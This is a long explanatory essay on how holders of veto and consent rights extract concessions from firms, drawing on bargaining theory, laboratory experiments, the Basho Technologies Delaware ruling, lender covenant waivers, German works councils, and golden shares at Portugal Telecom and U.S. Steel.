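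A mediocre fallback can still help the firm if the talks might collapse without anyone choosing to end them, for example because a lender withdraws or the minister loses office. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, study groups in which any failed round may end the negotiations and leave each member with a set sum. When everyone has to agree, as a firm and a veto holder must, a member with a larger sum gets more. If both sides settle because they fear a collapse, and they bargain equally well, the firm's $4 billion fallback lowers the price of consent from $5 billion to $3 billion, as the formula implies. The value of a mediocre fallback therefore depends on what might end the talks, and it is worth little if only the firm's own decision to leave could end them.

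### When the firm can ask again

Ali and colleagues find that repeated proposals can eliminate the proposer's advantage, but that the proposer can sometimes keep it by making a modest offer first. Which happens depends partly on the kind of concession the two sides are discussing.

Suppose the firm offers cash for the holder's consent, which would gain the firm $6 billion. The firm knows that the holder needs either $1 billion or $4 billion to be no worse off, but not which. If it could make only one offer, it would offer $1 billion if it thought the chance that this was enough was above 40 percent. If it can raise its offer later, the low offer fails. A patient holder that needs only $1 billion would refuse it, expecting the firm to conclude that the holder probably needs $4 billion and to raise its offer to that amount. The firm ends up paying close to $4 billion whichever kind of holder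 it faces.

Economists call this argument the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who made it about a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the goods. The seller keeps cutting its price, so if both are patient and there is certainly a gain to share, the buyer pays only about the lowest value the seller thinks it might place on them. A veto holder can likewise gain leverage from a threat it would not carry out, as long as the firm thinks it might and cannot stop itself from improving its offer.

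The firm can do better when the two sides bargain over a policy, such as how much of an old plant to keep open, than when they bargain over money. Ali and colleagues attribute this to preferences that peak at a particular policy, beyond which a holder doesn't want further change. Every holder prefers more money to less, so even an undemanding one will refuse a low first offer if it expects a higher one to follow. But a holder that wants only a small policy change has no reason to wait for a larger one. The firm can therefore use a modest first proposal to distinguish this holder from one that wants more, and then hold out against the more demanding one.

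Ali and colleagues find that where the prevailing norm favours the holder of the blocking right, a proposer who can propose again can end up worse off than one limited to a single offer. The firm might then gain by committing to make only one offer, though directors whose project would earn billions will struggle to convince anyone that they won't ask again.

### Veto players in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested how far people behave as these models predict, mostly with committees that divide money. Winter shows that, in theory, members of such a committee who have no veto earn nothing in equilibrium, because the veto member can always wait for a better division. In his 1996 version of the model, the other members keep something if waiting reduces the value of what members receive, and their share shrinks towards zero as that loss gets smaller.

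Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) tested that version in *Veto power in committees*. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*, the money shrank by 50 percent when a proposal failed in "urgent" committees and by 5 percent in the others. Committees with a veto player took longer to agree than those without one, so they wasted more money, and they also reached less consensus. A veto made a member much more powerful when that member made the proposal, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. The delays are the biggest departure from the theory, which predicts that fully informed bargainers will settle at once.

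In those committees, one agreement ended the matter, but a firm with a special share in its articles may need consent repeatedly. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied three-member committees that divided 60 tokens in every round. One member had a veto, and a proposal passed if that member and at least one other voted for it. If it failed, the last agreed division applied again. A computer picked the starting division at random, and chance decided when the game ended. Some committees played games with an expected length of four rounds, which gave members a reason to think ahead, and others played games with an expected length of two.

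Nunnari's theory predicts that the veto player's share gradually rises until it has nearly everything. In each round the veto player needs only one other vote, and gets it by offering that member tokens taken from the third. The member who accepts gains now but will bargain from a weaker position later, so a patient member demands more and the process takes longer.

The experiment largely confirmed this. The veto player's average share rose over the course of a game, but more slowly in the longer games. When a veto player's own proposal passed, the veto player gained an average of 7.7 tokens in the longer games and 12.8 in the shorter ones. The partner whose vote the veto player bought gained 9.0 tokens in the longer games and 5.8 in the shorter ones. Once a division gave most of the money to the veto player, the committee moved away from it only 2 or 3 percent of the time.

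On average, the other members' proposals offered the veto player slightly less than it already had, in line with the theory. But the proposals that passed gave it 3.9 tokens more in the longer games and 6.8 more in the shorter ones, so the other members often had to offer it more than the status quo to get a proposal through.

But players did not take everything, or take it as quickly as the theory predicts. Divisions that gave most of the money to the veto player made up 36 percent of outcomes in the longer games and 43 percent in the shorter ones. Divisions that gave all three members a substantial amount survived from one round to the next 80 percent of the time in the longer games and 55 percent in the shorter ones, although the theory predicts that they would break down quickly. Many participants seem to have left a reasonable division alone.

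These results probably overstate what a holder could get from a firm. Nunnari's veto player made a third of the proposals that came to a vote and could play the other two members off against each other. The holder of a pure veto right cannot make proposals and faces only one other party, the firm. In Nunnari's theory, a veto player that can never propose cannot improve on its initial share. The games also lasted only a few rounds and involved small sums. Still, they suggest that a firm that needs consent repeatedly risks having each concession become the starting point for the next request.

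### Basho Technologies

One investor in an American start-up used nearly all of these methods at once. Laster (2018) reconstructed what happened from 866 exhibits and a four-day trial in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*. J. Travis Laster is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important American company disputes.

Basho made database software and spent more than it earned, so it had to keep raising money by selling new shares. Georgetown, a fund run by the lawyer Chester Davenport, first invested in February 2011, when Basho sold its Series D preferred stock. It invested another $5 million in the Series F round in June 2012. The terms barred Basho from issuing shares that ranked above or equal to Series F without the consent of the holders of most of that series. Georgetown held the majority, so it could block almost any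 new investment by not consenting, since few investors would put money into a struggling company for shares that ranked behind everyone else's.

Davenport wrote that Georgetown was now "the sole life line of the Company for money" and that it had "negative control", the power over a firm that comes from being able to block its alternatives. He wanted to sell Basho in early 2013 and expected Georgetown to take the largest share of the price.

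In September 2012 Basho's chief executive, Don Rippert, obtained an offer from Updata, a venture capital firm, to invest $10 million at a valuation of $71 million. The deal would have removed some of Georgetown's blocking rights, and Georgetown refused consent. It offered a loan instead, eventually of up to $7.5 million at 7.5 percent interest, with the right to convert the debt into Series F shares. It also insisted that Basho hire Cowen, an investment bank with long-standing ties to Georgetown, as its adviser. The directors dropped Updata and began to negotiate the loan. Georgetown's refusal was easy to believe because it could keep Basho alive with its own money, on its own terms, so blocking Updata did not put its investment at risk.

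Rippert then brought an offer of $3.75 million from Tokyo Electron, one of Basho's customers, at a valuation of $81.5 million. Georgetown blocked that too. Rippert resigned in October. In December the board approved the loan. At the same meeting it approved the Tokyo Electron investment, which Davenport had opposed only while it might have let Basho do without the loan.

The loan gave Davenport another way to delay. Basho could draw up to $1.5 million a month, and Georgetown had to pay within fifteen business days of each request. It paid the first on time, but took seven weeks to pay the second, nearly eight to pay the third, and eight to finish paying the fourth. Davenport told a colleague that he meant to use the money "to force Management to cooperate". Georgetown also began examining how Basho spent each payment, although the contract gave it no right to do so.

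By the autumn of 2013 Basho was running out of cash. Cowen had approached 84 investors, and the only one to express interest had dropped out. Georgetown had separately turned away NewSpring, another venture firm, because the joint investment it proposed was "too attractive to the new investors and not sufficiently attractive to us". On November 4 Georgetown proposed a Series G round and gave the board 72 hours to answer. A committee of directors rejected the terms as too one-sided. Davenport threatened to cut off the loan, and on November 7 the committee gave in and recommended negotiating a deal.

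Two weeks later, Southeast, an investment group, made a better offer. Davenport told his team to "play along with them until time runs out". In December he suggested holding back Georgetown's demands until it was too late for Basho to make a deal with anyone else. For two months he and a colleague alternated between support and hostility, skipped calls and ignored questions. On January 17, 2014, Southeast's most important backer pulled out, and Basho's chief executive resigned. The chairman doubted that the company could pay its staff. At 10:40 that night, Georgetown sent a revised offer that would expire in 19 hours and 20 minutes. The board accepted it the next day.

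| Terms | Georgetown, November 2013 | Southeast, November 2013 | Georgetown, January 2014 (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money from the investor | $2.575 million | $12.5 million, and $10 million more if needed | $2.5 million |
| Paid to Series G holders before other shareholders in a sale | 3 times their investment | 2 times | 2 times, or 1 time for some sales in 2014 |
| Annual dividend | 8% | 5% | 8% |
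| Board seats the investor could fill | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 7 |
| Votes per share after conversion | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Georgetown thus gained most of the votes and board seats for $2.5 million in new money. The other $7.5 million of its investment came from converting the loan into shares.

A threat to refuse permanently would have been weak by this point, because Georgetown had about $13 million in Basho's shares and $7.5 million in the loan, and might have lost much of that if the company had failed. Davenport avoided having to choose between losing the money and giving way. He kept Basho talking until it would miss payroll without a deal, then named his terms when the directors had no time to make a counteroffer. His comparison to poker in one email was fair, since the directors could not be sure that he would let the company die and could not risk finding out.

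Southeast might not have rescued Basho even if Georgetown had cooperated. Southeast had no committed fund and needed its backers' approval for each deal, and the most important backer never agreed. He had his own doubts about the investment, though some of them concerned Davenport.

Georgetown gained little from its victory. It had planned to sell the rest of the Series G shares to other investors, but by mid-March it had raised only $67,500 from them. Laster found that investors took the harsh terms as a sign either that Basho was desperate or that Georgetown mistreated its partners. Georgetown kept blocking financing that would have diluted its stake, including a $45 million round in March 2015 at a valuation of $130 million. Basho defaulted on a loan from another lender in September 2016 and stopped operating by May 2017. In July a court in Washington State placed it in receivership, and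 the receiver liquidated the company, whose shares were worthless.

### When blocking becomes control

Basho's co-founder, Earl Galleher, and other shareholders sued. As a director, Davenport owed the company a duty of loyalty. Georgetown was only a shareholder, and under Delaware law a shareholder may normally use its rights in its own interest. But it takes on a director's duties if it controls the company, either generally or for one transaction. Georgetown had less than half of the votes before the Series G round, so the plaintiffs had to prove that it had actually controlled the decision to accept that round, not just that it could have.

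Laster held that a blocking right on its own is very unlikely to prove control. The company's circumstances matter a great deal. A company that is profitable or can borrow may be little affected by an investor's right to stop it from issuing shares. Basho could not borrow elsewhere and regularly needed new investors, so Georgetown could use the same right to cut off its cash. In terms of the price formula, the veto's legal weight depended on Basho's fallback.

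Georgetown had also done much more than refuse consent. It withheld money it had promised to lend, misled both Basho and Southeast about its intentions, and worked with Cowen behind the managers' backs. Davenport threatened to sue Galleher and the chief executive personally. Laster based the finding of control on all of this, along with Georgetown's large stake and its right to appoint two directors. He wrote that he would not have found control if Georgetown "only had exercised its consent right".

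Because Laster found that Georgetown controlled the decision and stood on both sides of the deal, it and Davenport had to prove that the Series G round was entirely fair, in both process and price. They called no expert to defend the terms, and argued that the price must have been fair because nobody else had made an offer that Basho could accept. Laster replied that the lack of other offers was better evidence that Georgetown had driven investors away. Georgetown and Davenport also pointed out that Galleher had voted for the deal, but Laster gave this no weight because the directors' only alternative had been to let the company collapse.

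To measure the damage, Laster used two valuations that Basho had commissioned for tax purposes, which put its common stock at 43 cents a share at the end of 2012 and 13 cents when the Series G round closed. At those prices, the plaintiffs' holdings had fallen from $20,268,878 to $2,778,228, and he ordered Georgetown and Davenport to pay the difference of $17,490,650. He added the remaining $2,778,228 for how they ran the company afterwards, which included loans and consulting contracts with their own affiliates. A Georgetown employee who had joined the board was also liable for that second sum. Davenport appealed, and a three-justice panel of the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019), a two-page order that endorsed the trial court's findings without adding new reasoning.

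Mundiya, Seidel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* that consent rights like Georgetown's are common in start-ups. They read the ruling as leaving investors free to use such rights to their own advantage. On that reading, before Delaware changed its law on controlling shareholders in 2025, an investor could still have refused Updata's money and offered its own loan. Georgetown's first use of its veto would probably have been lawful if it had stopped there.

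## How consent on one matter buys conduct on another

The price formula gives the concession in dollars, but both sides can often do better if the firm offers something other than cash. In the earlier example, the firm has a project worth $10 billion and a fallback worth $4 billion, and the holder doesn't care whether the project goes ahead. With equal bargaining power, consent costs the firm $3 billion in cash. Suppose the holder is a government that wants to use the firm's software in its own offices. Access would cost the firm $0.2 billion in servers and support and be worth $2 billion to the government.

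Adding access to the deal raises the joint gain from $6 billion to $7.8 billion, which gives each side $3.9 billion. The firm grants access and pays $1.9 billion in cash. Consent now costs the firm $2.1 billion instead of $3 billion, and the government gets $3.9 billion in value instead of $3 billion.

The purpose of the veto doesn't affect this calculation. Two parties looking for the cheapest way to pay for consent compare what each concession is worth to the holder with what it costs the firm. Cash is worth exactly what it costs, while access is worth ten times what it costs. A promise to keep the firm's shares in domestic hands might compare better or worse than either, but serving the veto's purpose gives it no extra weight. The cheapest concession can therefore easily be unrelated to that purpose.

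The government could also have bought the software. If it bargained equally well, it would pay $1.1 billion, halfway between the cost and the value. It would still collect $3 billion for its consent, so the firm would again provide access and pay a net $1.9 billion. Linkage, making consent on one matter depend on conduct in another, doesn't change the outcome here because the two sides can settle each matter separately in cash. It matters when one of them can't pay or accept cash.

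### Why governments seldom ask for cash

If the government cannot take money, it gains $2 billion from access alone and the firm gains $5.8 billion, so the government will look for something else to ask for. Suppose keeping an old plant open would cost the firm $1.5 billion and be worth $1 billion to the government. Neither side would choose this if cash were available. Without cash, keeping the plant open is the better deal under Nash's rule, because it raises the product of the two gains from 11.6 to 12.9. The government ends up with $3 billion and the firm with $4.3 billion, which wastes half a billion dollars of their combined gain.

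Governments have several reasons to accept such waste. A minister who sells consent for cash usually has to give the money to the treasury, where others decide how to spend it. Workers who keep their jobs know the minister helped them, but few voters notice another billion in general revenue. A large payment made just after approval also looks as if the firm bought the decision, whereas a promise to keep a plant open can pass as industrial policy.

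In most democracies a ministry needs legal authority to charge a fee, and a minister who takes the money personally commits a crime. Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, add that no court will enforce a bribe. A politician who has taken one can ask for more, and the manager who paid it can't sue.

Trading consent for conduct has a similar weakness for the holder, because the firm may quietly let the promised conduct lapse once it has the consent. The holder can protect itself by asking for the conduct first, or by taking the lapse into account when the firm next needs its consent.

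### Trading jobs, subsidies and bribes

Shleifer and Vishny wanted to explain why state-owned firms employ so many people they don't need. One of their examples is an Italian state steel company's plant near Naples, which put people on the payroll and never produced anything. In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over the number of unneeded workers. The manager also represents the private shareholders. The treasury pays any subsidy but takes no part in the bargaining.

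Let L be the number of unneeded workers, w the wage of each, and J(L) what they are worth to the politician in political support. Let S be the net subsidy from the treasury, C(S) its political cost to the politician, and b any bribe that the manager pays. The firm earns a profit π before it hires these workers, and a fraction α of the profit belongs to the manager and private shareholders. The payoffs are

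politician: J(L) − C(S) + b

manager: απ + S − wL − b

C(S) is generally smaller than S, because the politician is spending other people's money. The two sides divide their gains by Nash's bargaining rule, and what each would get without an agreement depends on who controls hiring. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the extra jobs do society no good, since any votes they win for one politician are lost by another.

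The starting result is that if the politician and the firm's manager can bribe each other freely, the number of workers doesn't depend on who controls hiring or who owns the firm. Control only determines which of them pays the other. Either way, they hire until the last worker is worth exactly the wage to the politician.

In a made-up example, a privately owned firm earns $100 million a year, each unneeded worker costs it $50,000, and no subsidy is available. The first such worker is worth $80,000 a year to the minister, and each further one is worth $30 less than the one before. If bribes are possible, the firm takes on 1,000 of these workers, because the next would be worth less to the minister than the $50,000 the firm would spend. The firm pays the minister $42.5 million to stop at 1,000 if the minister controls hiring, but the minister has to pay the firm $57.5 million to hire that many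 if the manager controls it.

Without bribes, the number of workers added depends heavily on who controls hiring. A manager adds none, while a minister keeps adding workers until the profit is gone, at 2,000, even though the last one is worth only $20,000 to the minister.

A veto fits easily into Shleifer and Vishny's framework, although they did not model one. A minister with a veto can offer consent instead of money. Suppose the manager controls hiring, bribes are impossible, and the firm needs the minister's consent to a project that would add $100 million a year to its profit. Under Nash's rule, the firm hires about 890 unneeded workers, at a cost of $44 million a year.

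| Who controls hiring | Bribes possible? | Unneeded workers | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Yes | 1,000 | Firm pays minister $42.5 million |
| Manager | Yes | 1,000 | Minister pays firm $57.5 million |
| Minister | No | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Manager | No | 0 | Nothing |
| Manager, but minister can block a $100 million project | No | About 890 | Minister gives consent |

In the original model, a politician who doesn't control hiring can still buy jobs with subsidies. This is difficult if the firm is profitable, because the public objects to subsidies for rich shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny call this limit a "decency" constraint. They show that where it applies and bribes are impossible, a sufficiently profitable firm under its manager's control employs no unneeded workers. A politician with a veto can get around the constraint by offering consent instead of a subsidy,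 since consent costs the treasury nothing and few people would regard it as a gift to shareholders.

Shleifer and Vishny also warn against selling a firm's shares while keeping control of its decisions. When the state owns the firm, the treasury bears most of the cost of unneeded workers, so the politician has to overcome its objections. After the sale, private shareholders bear that cost, so the politician demands more workers, or larger bribes where bribery is possible. Politicians in the model always want control, and those who have it prefer private investors to own the profits. A government that privatises a company and keeps a special share is in a milder version of this position, because it controls only the decisions on the list.

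In Shleifer and Vishny's model, bribes from managers reduce waste because they let firms buy their way out of political demands. Shleifer and Vishny treat this as a case against political control, not as a defence of corruption. In *State Ownership and Corruption*, Billon and Gillanders (2015) tested the related prediction that firms with more state ownership pay less in bribes, and found that each additional percent of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in informal payments a year. This fits the model, but it is a correlation and concerns ownership, not vetoes. The model also assumes what politicians want, which Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge as its main limitation.

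### When linkage helps both sides

Scholars of diplomacy have studied linkage for longer than scholars of corporate control have. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known cases, countries seemed to be trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one area into others. They drew attention to a more benign reason for linking issues, to make possible agreements that benefit everyone involved.

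Suppose a firm and the government cannot pay each other in cash. A merger would gain the firm $6 billion but do the government $1 billion of harm. Keeping a plant open would be worth $3 billion to the government and cost the firm $1 billion. If they treat the two matters separately, the government blocks the merger and the firm closes the plant. If the government allows the merger in exchange for the firm keeping the plant open, the firm gains $5 billion overall and the government gains $2 billion.

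Now suppose the merger does the government no harm, and the government would have consented without asking for anything. Insisting on the plant gives the government a benefit worth $3 billion and cuts the firm's gain from $6 billion to $5 billion. Their combined gain is larger, but the firm is worse off than it would have been without linkage. If the plant were worth only $0.5 billion to the government, linkage would cost the firm twice as much as the government gained.

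In all three cases, an outsider would see a merger approved and a plant kept open, and could not tell from that whether linkage had helped the firm.

Even helpful linkage has a drawback. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that early writers on the subject also stressed the higher transaction costs of negotiating several issues together. A firm in a hurry may therefore prefer a worse deal on a single issue.

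### What lenders obtain after a breach

The best-measured evidence that influence extends beyond the event that triggers it comes from lenders. When a borrower breaks a financial covenant, for example by letting its net worth fall below a set level, the lender can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. The borrower then needs a waiver to carry on as before. The lender therefore has more power than a veto alone would give it, because it can demand its money back as well as refuse consent.

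Nini, Smith and Sufi found in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012) that between 10 and 20 percent of American nonfinancial public firms reported such a breach each year from 1996 to 2008. Lenders often demand more than higher interest and fees in return for a waiver. A 2009 draft of the article gives the example of Digital Generation Systems, which breached a limit on its debt in September 2005. Its lenders waived the breach, cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and raised the interest rate by one percentage point. They also tightened the limits on dividends and halved the amount the company could spend on equipment and other capital investment.

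It is harder to show that lenders cause firms to change course, because a firm in breach is usually doing badly and might have cut back anyway. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) addressed this by comparing firms just on either side of the threshold where the lender gains new rights. If a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion, a firm with $0.95 billion is hardly different from one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender can call in the loan. A sudden difference in investment between such firms probably comes from the lender's new power.

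The study covered loans made from 1994 to 2005 that required either a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. In the raw data, firms with the ratio requirement cut their investment from 8.6 percent of their capital per quarter before a breach to 5.1 percent afterwards. With the firms' condition and prospects held constant, investment across both groups fell by about one percentage point, or 13 percent of what the firms had been investing. The result was nearly the same for firms close to the threshold.

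The cuts were concentrated among firms that lenders had more reason to distrust. Among firms in breach, those with no earlier dealings with their lender cut investment by 1.7 percent of capital per quarter, while those with a long-standing lender cut it by 0.2 percent. Firms with large cash reserves, which managers can easily waste, cut investment by 2.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for firms with little cash.

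Some of this influence hardly appears in contracts. Lenders told Chava and Roberts that they sometimes "advised" managers to spend less. After breaching two covenants, the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises announced that it had chosen to postpone remodelling its restaurants, pending further talks with its lenders.

Some of the investment cuts that Chava and Roberts measured could have come from restrictions already written into the loans rather than from bargaining by lenders. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, studied a different type of covenant, which automatically restricts a borrower that crosses a threshold but leaves control with the shareholders. Investment also fell sharply at those borrowers.

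Management changes are harder to explain that way, since loan contracts rarely say who should be chief executive. In the 2009 draft, Nini and colleagues counted 4,412 new breaches and looked at forced departures of chief executives among the larger firms. Before a breach, about 1.5 percent of these firms forced out their chief executive each quarter. That share rose to 3 percent in the quarter of the breach and nearly 4 percent in the next. With the firms' performance held constant, a breach raised the chance of a forced departure within a year by almost four percentage points. Mentions of turnaround and restructuring advisers in company filings also jumped just after a breach.

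Lenders avoid giving direct orders because courts can hold them liable for interfering in management, but they can let a firm know what would make a waiver more likely. The doughnut company Krispy Kreme replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as one of its concessions after a breach. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018) found in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* that the number of independent directors rose by about 24 percent after breaches, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

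A missed financial target can lead to the chief executive's removal and the appointment of the lender's associates to the board. These concessions go well beyond the ratio that triggered the talks, but most are related in the sense used here, because the covenant exists to protect repayment and a better-run firm is more likely to repay.

### Whether the firm was better off

Chava and Roberts caution against reading the fall in investment as either good or bad. A lender may stop a wasteful project, or it may stop a good one because it shares the risk but not the extra profit. Earlier accounting studies, including work by Beneish and Press, found that breaches left shareholders poorer. Nini and colleagues reply that those studies emphasised the costs of a breach and did not allow for the improvements it might force on the firm.

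Nini and colleagues found that firms did better after breaching a loan covenant. In the following year, the firms' operating cash flow was higher, by 2.7 percent of assets, than that of firms whose performance had declined similarly. Share prices fell in the month when firms reported the breach, but over the next two years the shares returned about 5.4 percent a year more than their risk would predict. After five years, the cumulative excess return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms in trouble often recover on their own, which could produce the same pattern. Nini and colleagues adjusted for this, still found an improvement, and concluded that creditors raised the value of the average firm in breach.

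*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* offers more direct evidence of how this could happen. Using US Census Bureau data on individual workplaces, it finds that firms in breach cut jobs and investment mainly outside their core business and at their less productive sites. This pattern was strongest where managers' interests had diverged from shareholders', and where the main lenders knew the industry.

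This kind of leverage probably helped because the lenders had an interest in the firm's cash flow, knew enough to judge it, and were dealing with managers who had been spending too freely. A politician who wants jobs in a particular town, by contrast, gains from them whether or not they are good for the firm, at least until the firm is in danger of closing.

### Overtime and German works councils

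In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them within the company, can make demands further removed from the decision it has the power to block. The employer cannot lawfully act on some matters, including overtime, without the council's consent. Koch, in *Die Einigungsstelle nach dem BetrVG*, cites a 1991 Federal Labour Court ruling that the council has a say whenever a business needs overtime, however few employees it affects.

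A typical dispute reached the regional labour court in Hesse in 2005. *Zulässigkeit und Grenzen von Koppelungsgeschäften zwischen Betriebsrat und Arbeitgeber*, a German dissertation on such package deals, describes a company that had waited a long time for spare parts for an overdue repair job. When the parts came, it asked the works council to approve overtime. The council refused at first, then offered to agree if the company extended certain employees' fixed-term contracts.

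The employer in such a case can take the dispute to a conciliation board, whose decision replaces the council's consent. But the board costs money and takes time to set up, and the customer may have gone elsewhere by the time it decides. An employer that goes ahead without consent risks an injunction. Granting the council's wish often costs the employer less than either option.

Rieble, Klumpp and Gistel (2006), in *Rechtsmißbrauch in der Betriebsverfassung*, asked 1,800 German companies about their dealings with works councils in the winter of 2004–05. Of the 304 respondents with a council, 169 described conduct they considered abusive. About 40 percent of those 169 (some 22 percent of all 304) complained of package deals that tied together unrelated matters, and 51 percent of the 169 complained of deliberate delay.

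Councils made their approval of overtime depend on new hiring, more places for trainees or, during pay talks, a promise not to lock workers out. One council wanted free drinks in summer before it would support hairnets for hygiene. Another would agree to fewer smoking rooms only if the company released one more council member from ordinary work. Some members asked for bonuses or a company car for themselves.

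These figures are weak evidence of how common such deals are. Only employers answered, those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, and Rieble and colleagues say the result measures "felt" abuse. Employers also propose package deals. In one example from the dissertation, a carmaker reportedly offered to build a new gearbox at its home plant if the council accepted more flexible working hours. Volkswagen sometimes bought its council members' consent with large bonuses and pleasure trips, according to the same dissertation.

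German courts have treated some package deals differently from others. In 1987 the Federal Labour Court accepted that a council may attach conditions that compensate employees for a measure it would otherwise reject. In 1990 the regional labour court in Nuremberg saw nothing wrong in principle with a council seeking a noise allowance in return for approving overtime, because the law lists no grounds on which a council must base its refusal in such matters. A Hamburg labour court took the same view in 1993. Supporters of this approach add that package deals settle disputes quickly and keep them out of court.

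Rieble and colleagues call this a minority view. They argue that a works council, unlike a private party, has only the powers the law gives it for particular purposes, so the purpose of each power limits what the council may ask for in return for using it. Under their test, a council asked to approve overtime may seek better terms for the people working it, but not other benefits. Even under this test, the council that wanted contracts extended could have argued that more staff would reduce the need for overtime.

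Few such questions reach the courts, partly because an employer that accepts a package deal implicitly agrees not to challenge it. Package deals are rarer when a company wants to hire or transfer someone, because the law then limits the council to listed grounds for refusal and sets a deadline for its answer. If the council attaches a condition that plainly falls outside those grounds, the employer can ignore it and wait for the deadline to pass.

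## What governments have obtained for their consent

In return for their consent, governments have obtained jobs, foreign investments, changes to a newsroom and a promised share of revenue. Some held a special share in the company, which gives leverage for as long as the share exists. Others could only give or withhold regulatory approval, and that leverage normally ends once the regulator decides. At U.S. Steel, the government used its power of approval to obtain a special share.

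### Portugal Telecom and Vivo

In 2010 Portugal Telecom (PT) and Spain's Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, the holding company that controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Vivo mattered far more to PT, supplying 56 percent of its revenue-generating subscribers and only 8 percent of Telefónica's, according to *An Iberian falling out* (Curwen 2011). But Telefónica wanted to merge Vivo with its loss-making fixed-line business in Brazil, and in May it offered €5.7 billion for PT's half. PT's board refused. Telefónica raised its offer to €6.5 billion, and then to €7.15 billion the day before PT's shareholders met to vote. The last offer exceeded PT's entire market value when the bidding began, according to *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo* (Hatton 2010).

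Portugal's government first tried to defeat Telefónica's bid for Vivo in the shareholder vote by telling the state bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos, which held 7.3 percent of Portugal Telecom (PT), to oppose the sale, according to Telecompaper's *Portugal govt advises Caixa to veto Telefonica's Vivo bid*. On June 30, 74 percent voted in favour anyway, and the government blocked the sale with its golden share, which gave it the final say on strategic decisions. PT's chairman told The Wall Street Journal that the board had been convinced the golden share "wasn't applicable in this situation", Fierce Network reported.

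The prime minister, José Sócrates, said he was acting in the national interest, which required PT to have scale. PT's managers had made much the same argument. Its chief executive had warned that selling Vivo would "amputate PT's future", and Curwen finds it understandable that the board did not want to rely on its home market during a European banking crisis. The shareholders preferred to sell for €7.15 billion.

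Eight days later the European Court of Justice ruled that Portugal's special rights in PT were unlawful. The government still had leverage, because Telefónica was in a hurry and Curwen estimates that enforcing the ruling would have taken about two more years. The government said it respected the decision and would look for ways to comply that also protected national interests. Some analysts took this to mean that it would try to wring concessions from Telefónica, according to City AM's *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU*.

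Telefónica let its offer lapse on July 16 and threatened to dissolve the joint venture. It could also have stopped Vivo from paying dividends, which Curwen thinks would have put PT under severe financial pressure because of its debts.

The two companies settled on July 28. Telefónica agreed to pay €7.5 billion, €3 billion of it in later instalments, according to Telecompaper's *PT to sell Vivo to Telefonica, buy stake in Oi* (2010). At the same time, PT agreed to spend up to 8.4 billion reais, about €3.7 billion, on 22.4 percent of Oi, Brazil's largest fixed-line company and fourth-largest mobile operator. Fierce Network, citing the Spanish newspaper El País, reported that the Portuguese government had cleared the sale before either board approved it.

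The extra €350 million, about 5 percent, went to PT and not to the treasury. The government's gain was that PT stayed in Brazil, which took about half the proceeds. Nobody published an agreement to exchange the government's consent for these gains. Curwen infers one from the price, since Telefónica had no reason to pay more than the shareholders had already accepted unless the government had agreed not to object. He adds that cash alone would not explain why the government dropped its veto. Sócrates came close to confirming an agreement when he said afterwards, according to Connectivity Business, that using the golden share had enabled PT to negotiate the deal with Oi and get more money from Telefónica.

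The stake in Oi was a related concession, because it addressed the reason the government gave for its veto. The higher price is harder to classify, because it enriched a company that the government considered strategic but compensated nobody for a loss of scale.

The government gave up its special rights in July 2011 as a condition of the €78 billion rescue of Portugal's public finances. PT and Oi announced a full merger in 2013, which Leins (2020), in *How a Mega-Merger Nearly Destroyed a Brazilian Telecom Giant*, ranks among the more disastrous in the industry. In July 2014 the investment firm Rioforte failed to repay an €847 million loan from PT that PT had not told Oi about. Oi then sold PT's Portuguese business to the European group Altice for €7.4 billion, and in June 2016 Oi filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in Brazil's history. The veto did not cause the bad loan, but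 without it PT could have used the cash to clear its debts, as Curwen points out, and might never have tied itself to Oi.

### U.S. Steel

The United States government held no share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy the company in December 2023. But the president can prohibit a foreign takeover that threatens national security, on the advice of a committee of officials known as CFIUS. President Biden prohibited this one in January 2025. President Trump reversed the decision in June and allowed the $14.9 billion purchase on conditions, including a golden share for the government.

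Nippon Steel apparently proposed the golden share itself. Washington wanted to oversee the investments that Nippon Steel had pledged to make, about $11 billion by 2028, and the company's chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, said that it "made a straightforward response by proposing a golden share", according to Jiji Press' *Golden Shares in Spotlight for Economic Security, Investment* (2025). The offer was still a concession in exchange for consent. Nippon Steel had spent a year and a half on the acquisition and would have owed U.S. Steel $565 million if the deal had failed, so its alternative to an agreement was poor. The share also placed little burden on the company, at least at first, since it required no cash, and it made the investment pledges more believable.

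The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel has no expiry date. It gives the government a say in appointing a director and lets it block several decisions, including moving production abroad. According to ECGI, the president holds these powers personally while in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Some of the powers have little to do with security in the usual sense. *The rise of golden shares* (2025), a review of recent cases by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the government can even stop the company from changing its name. The administration argued that a country needs its own steel industry, and that promises to maintain one are worth little unless they can be enforced.

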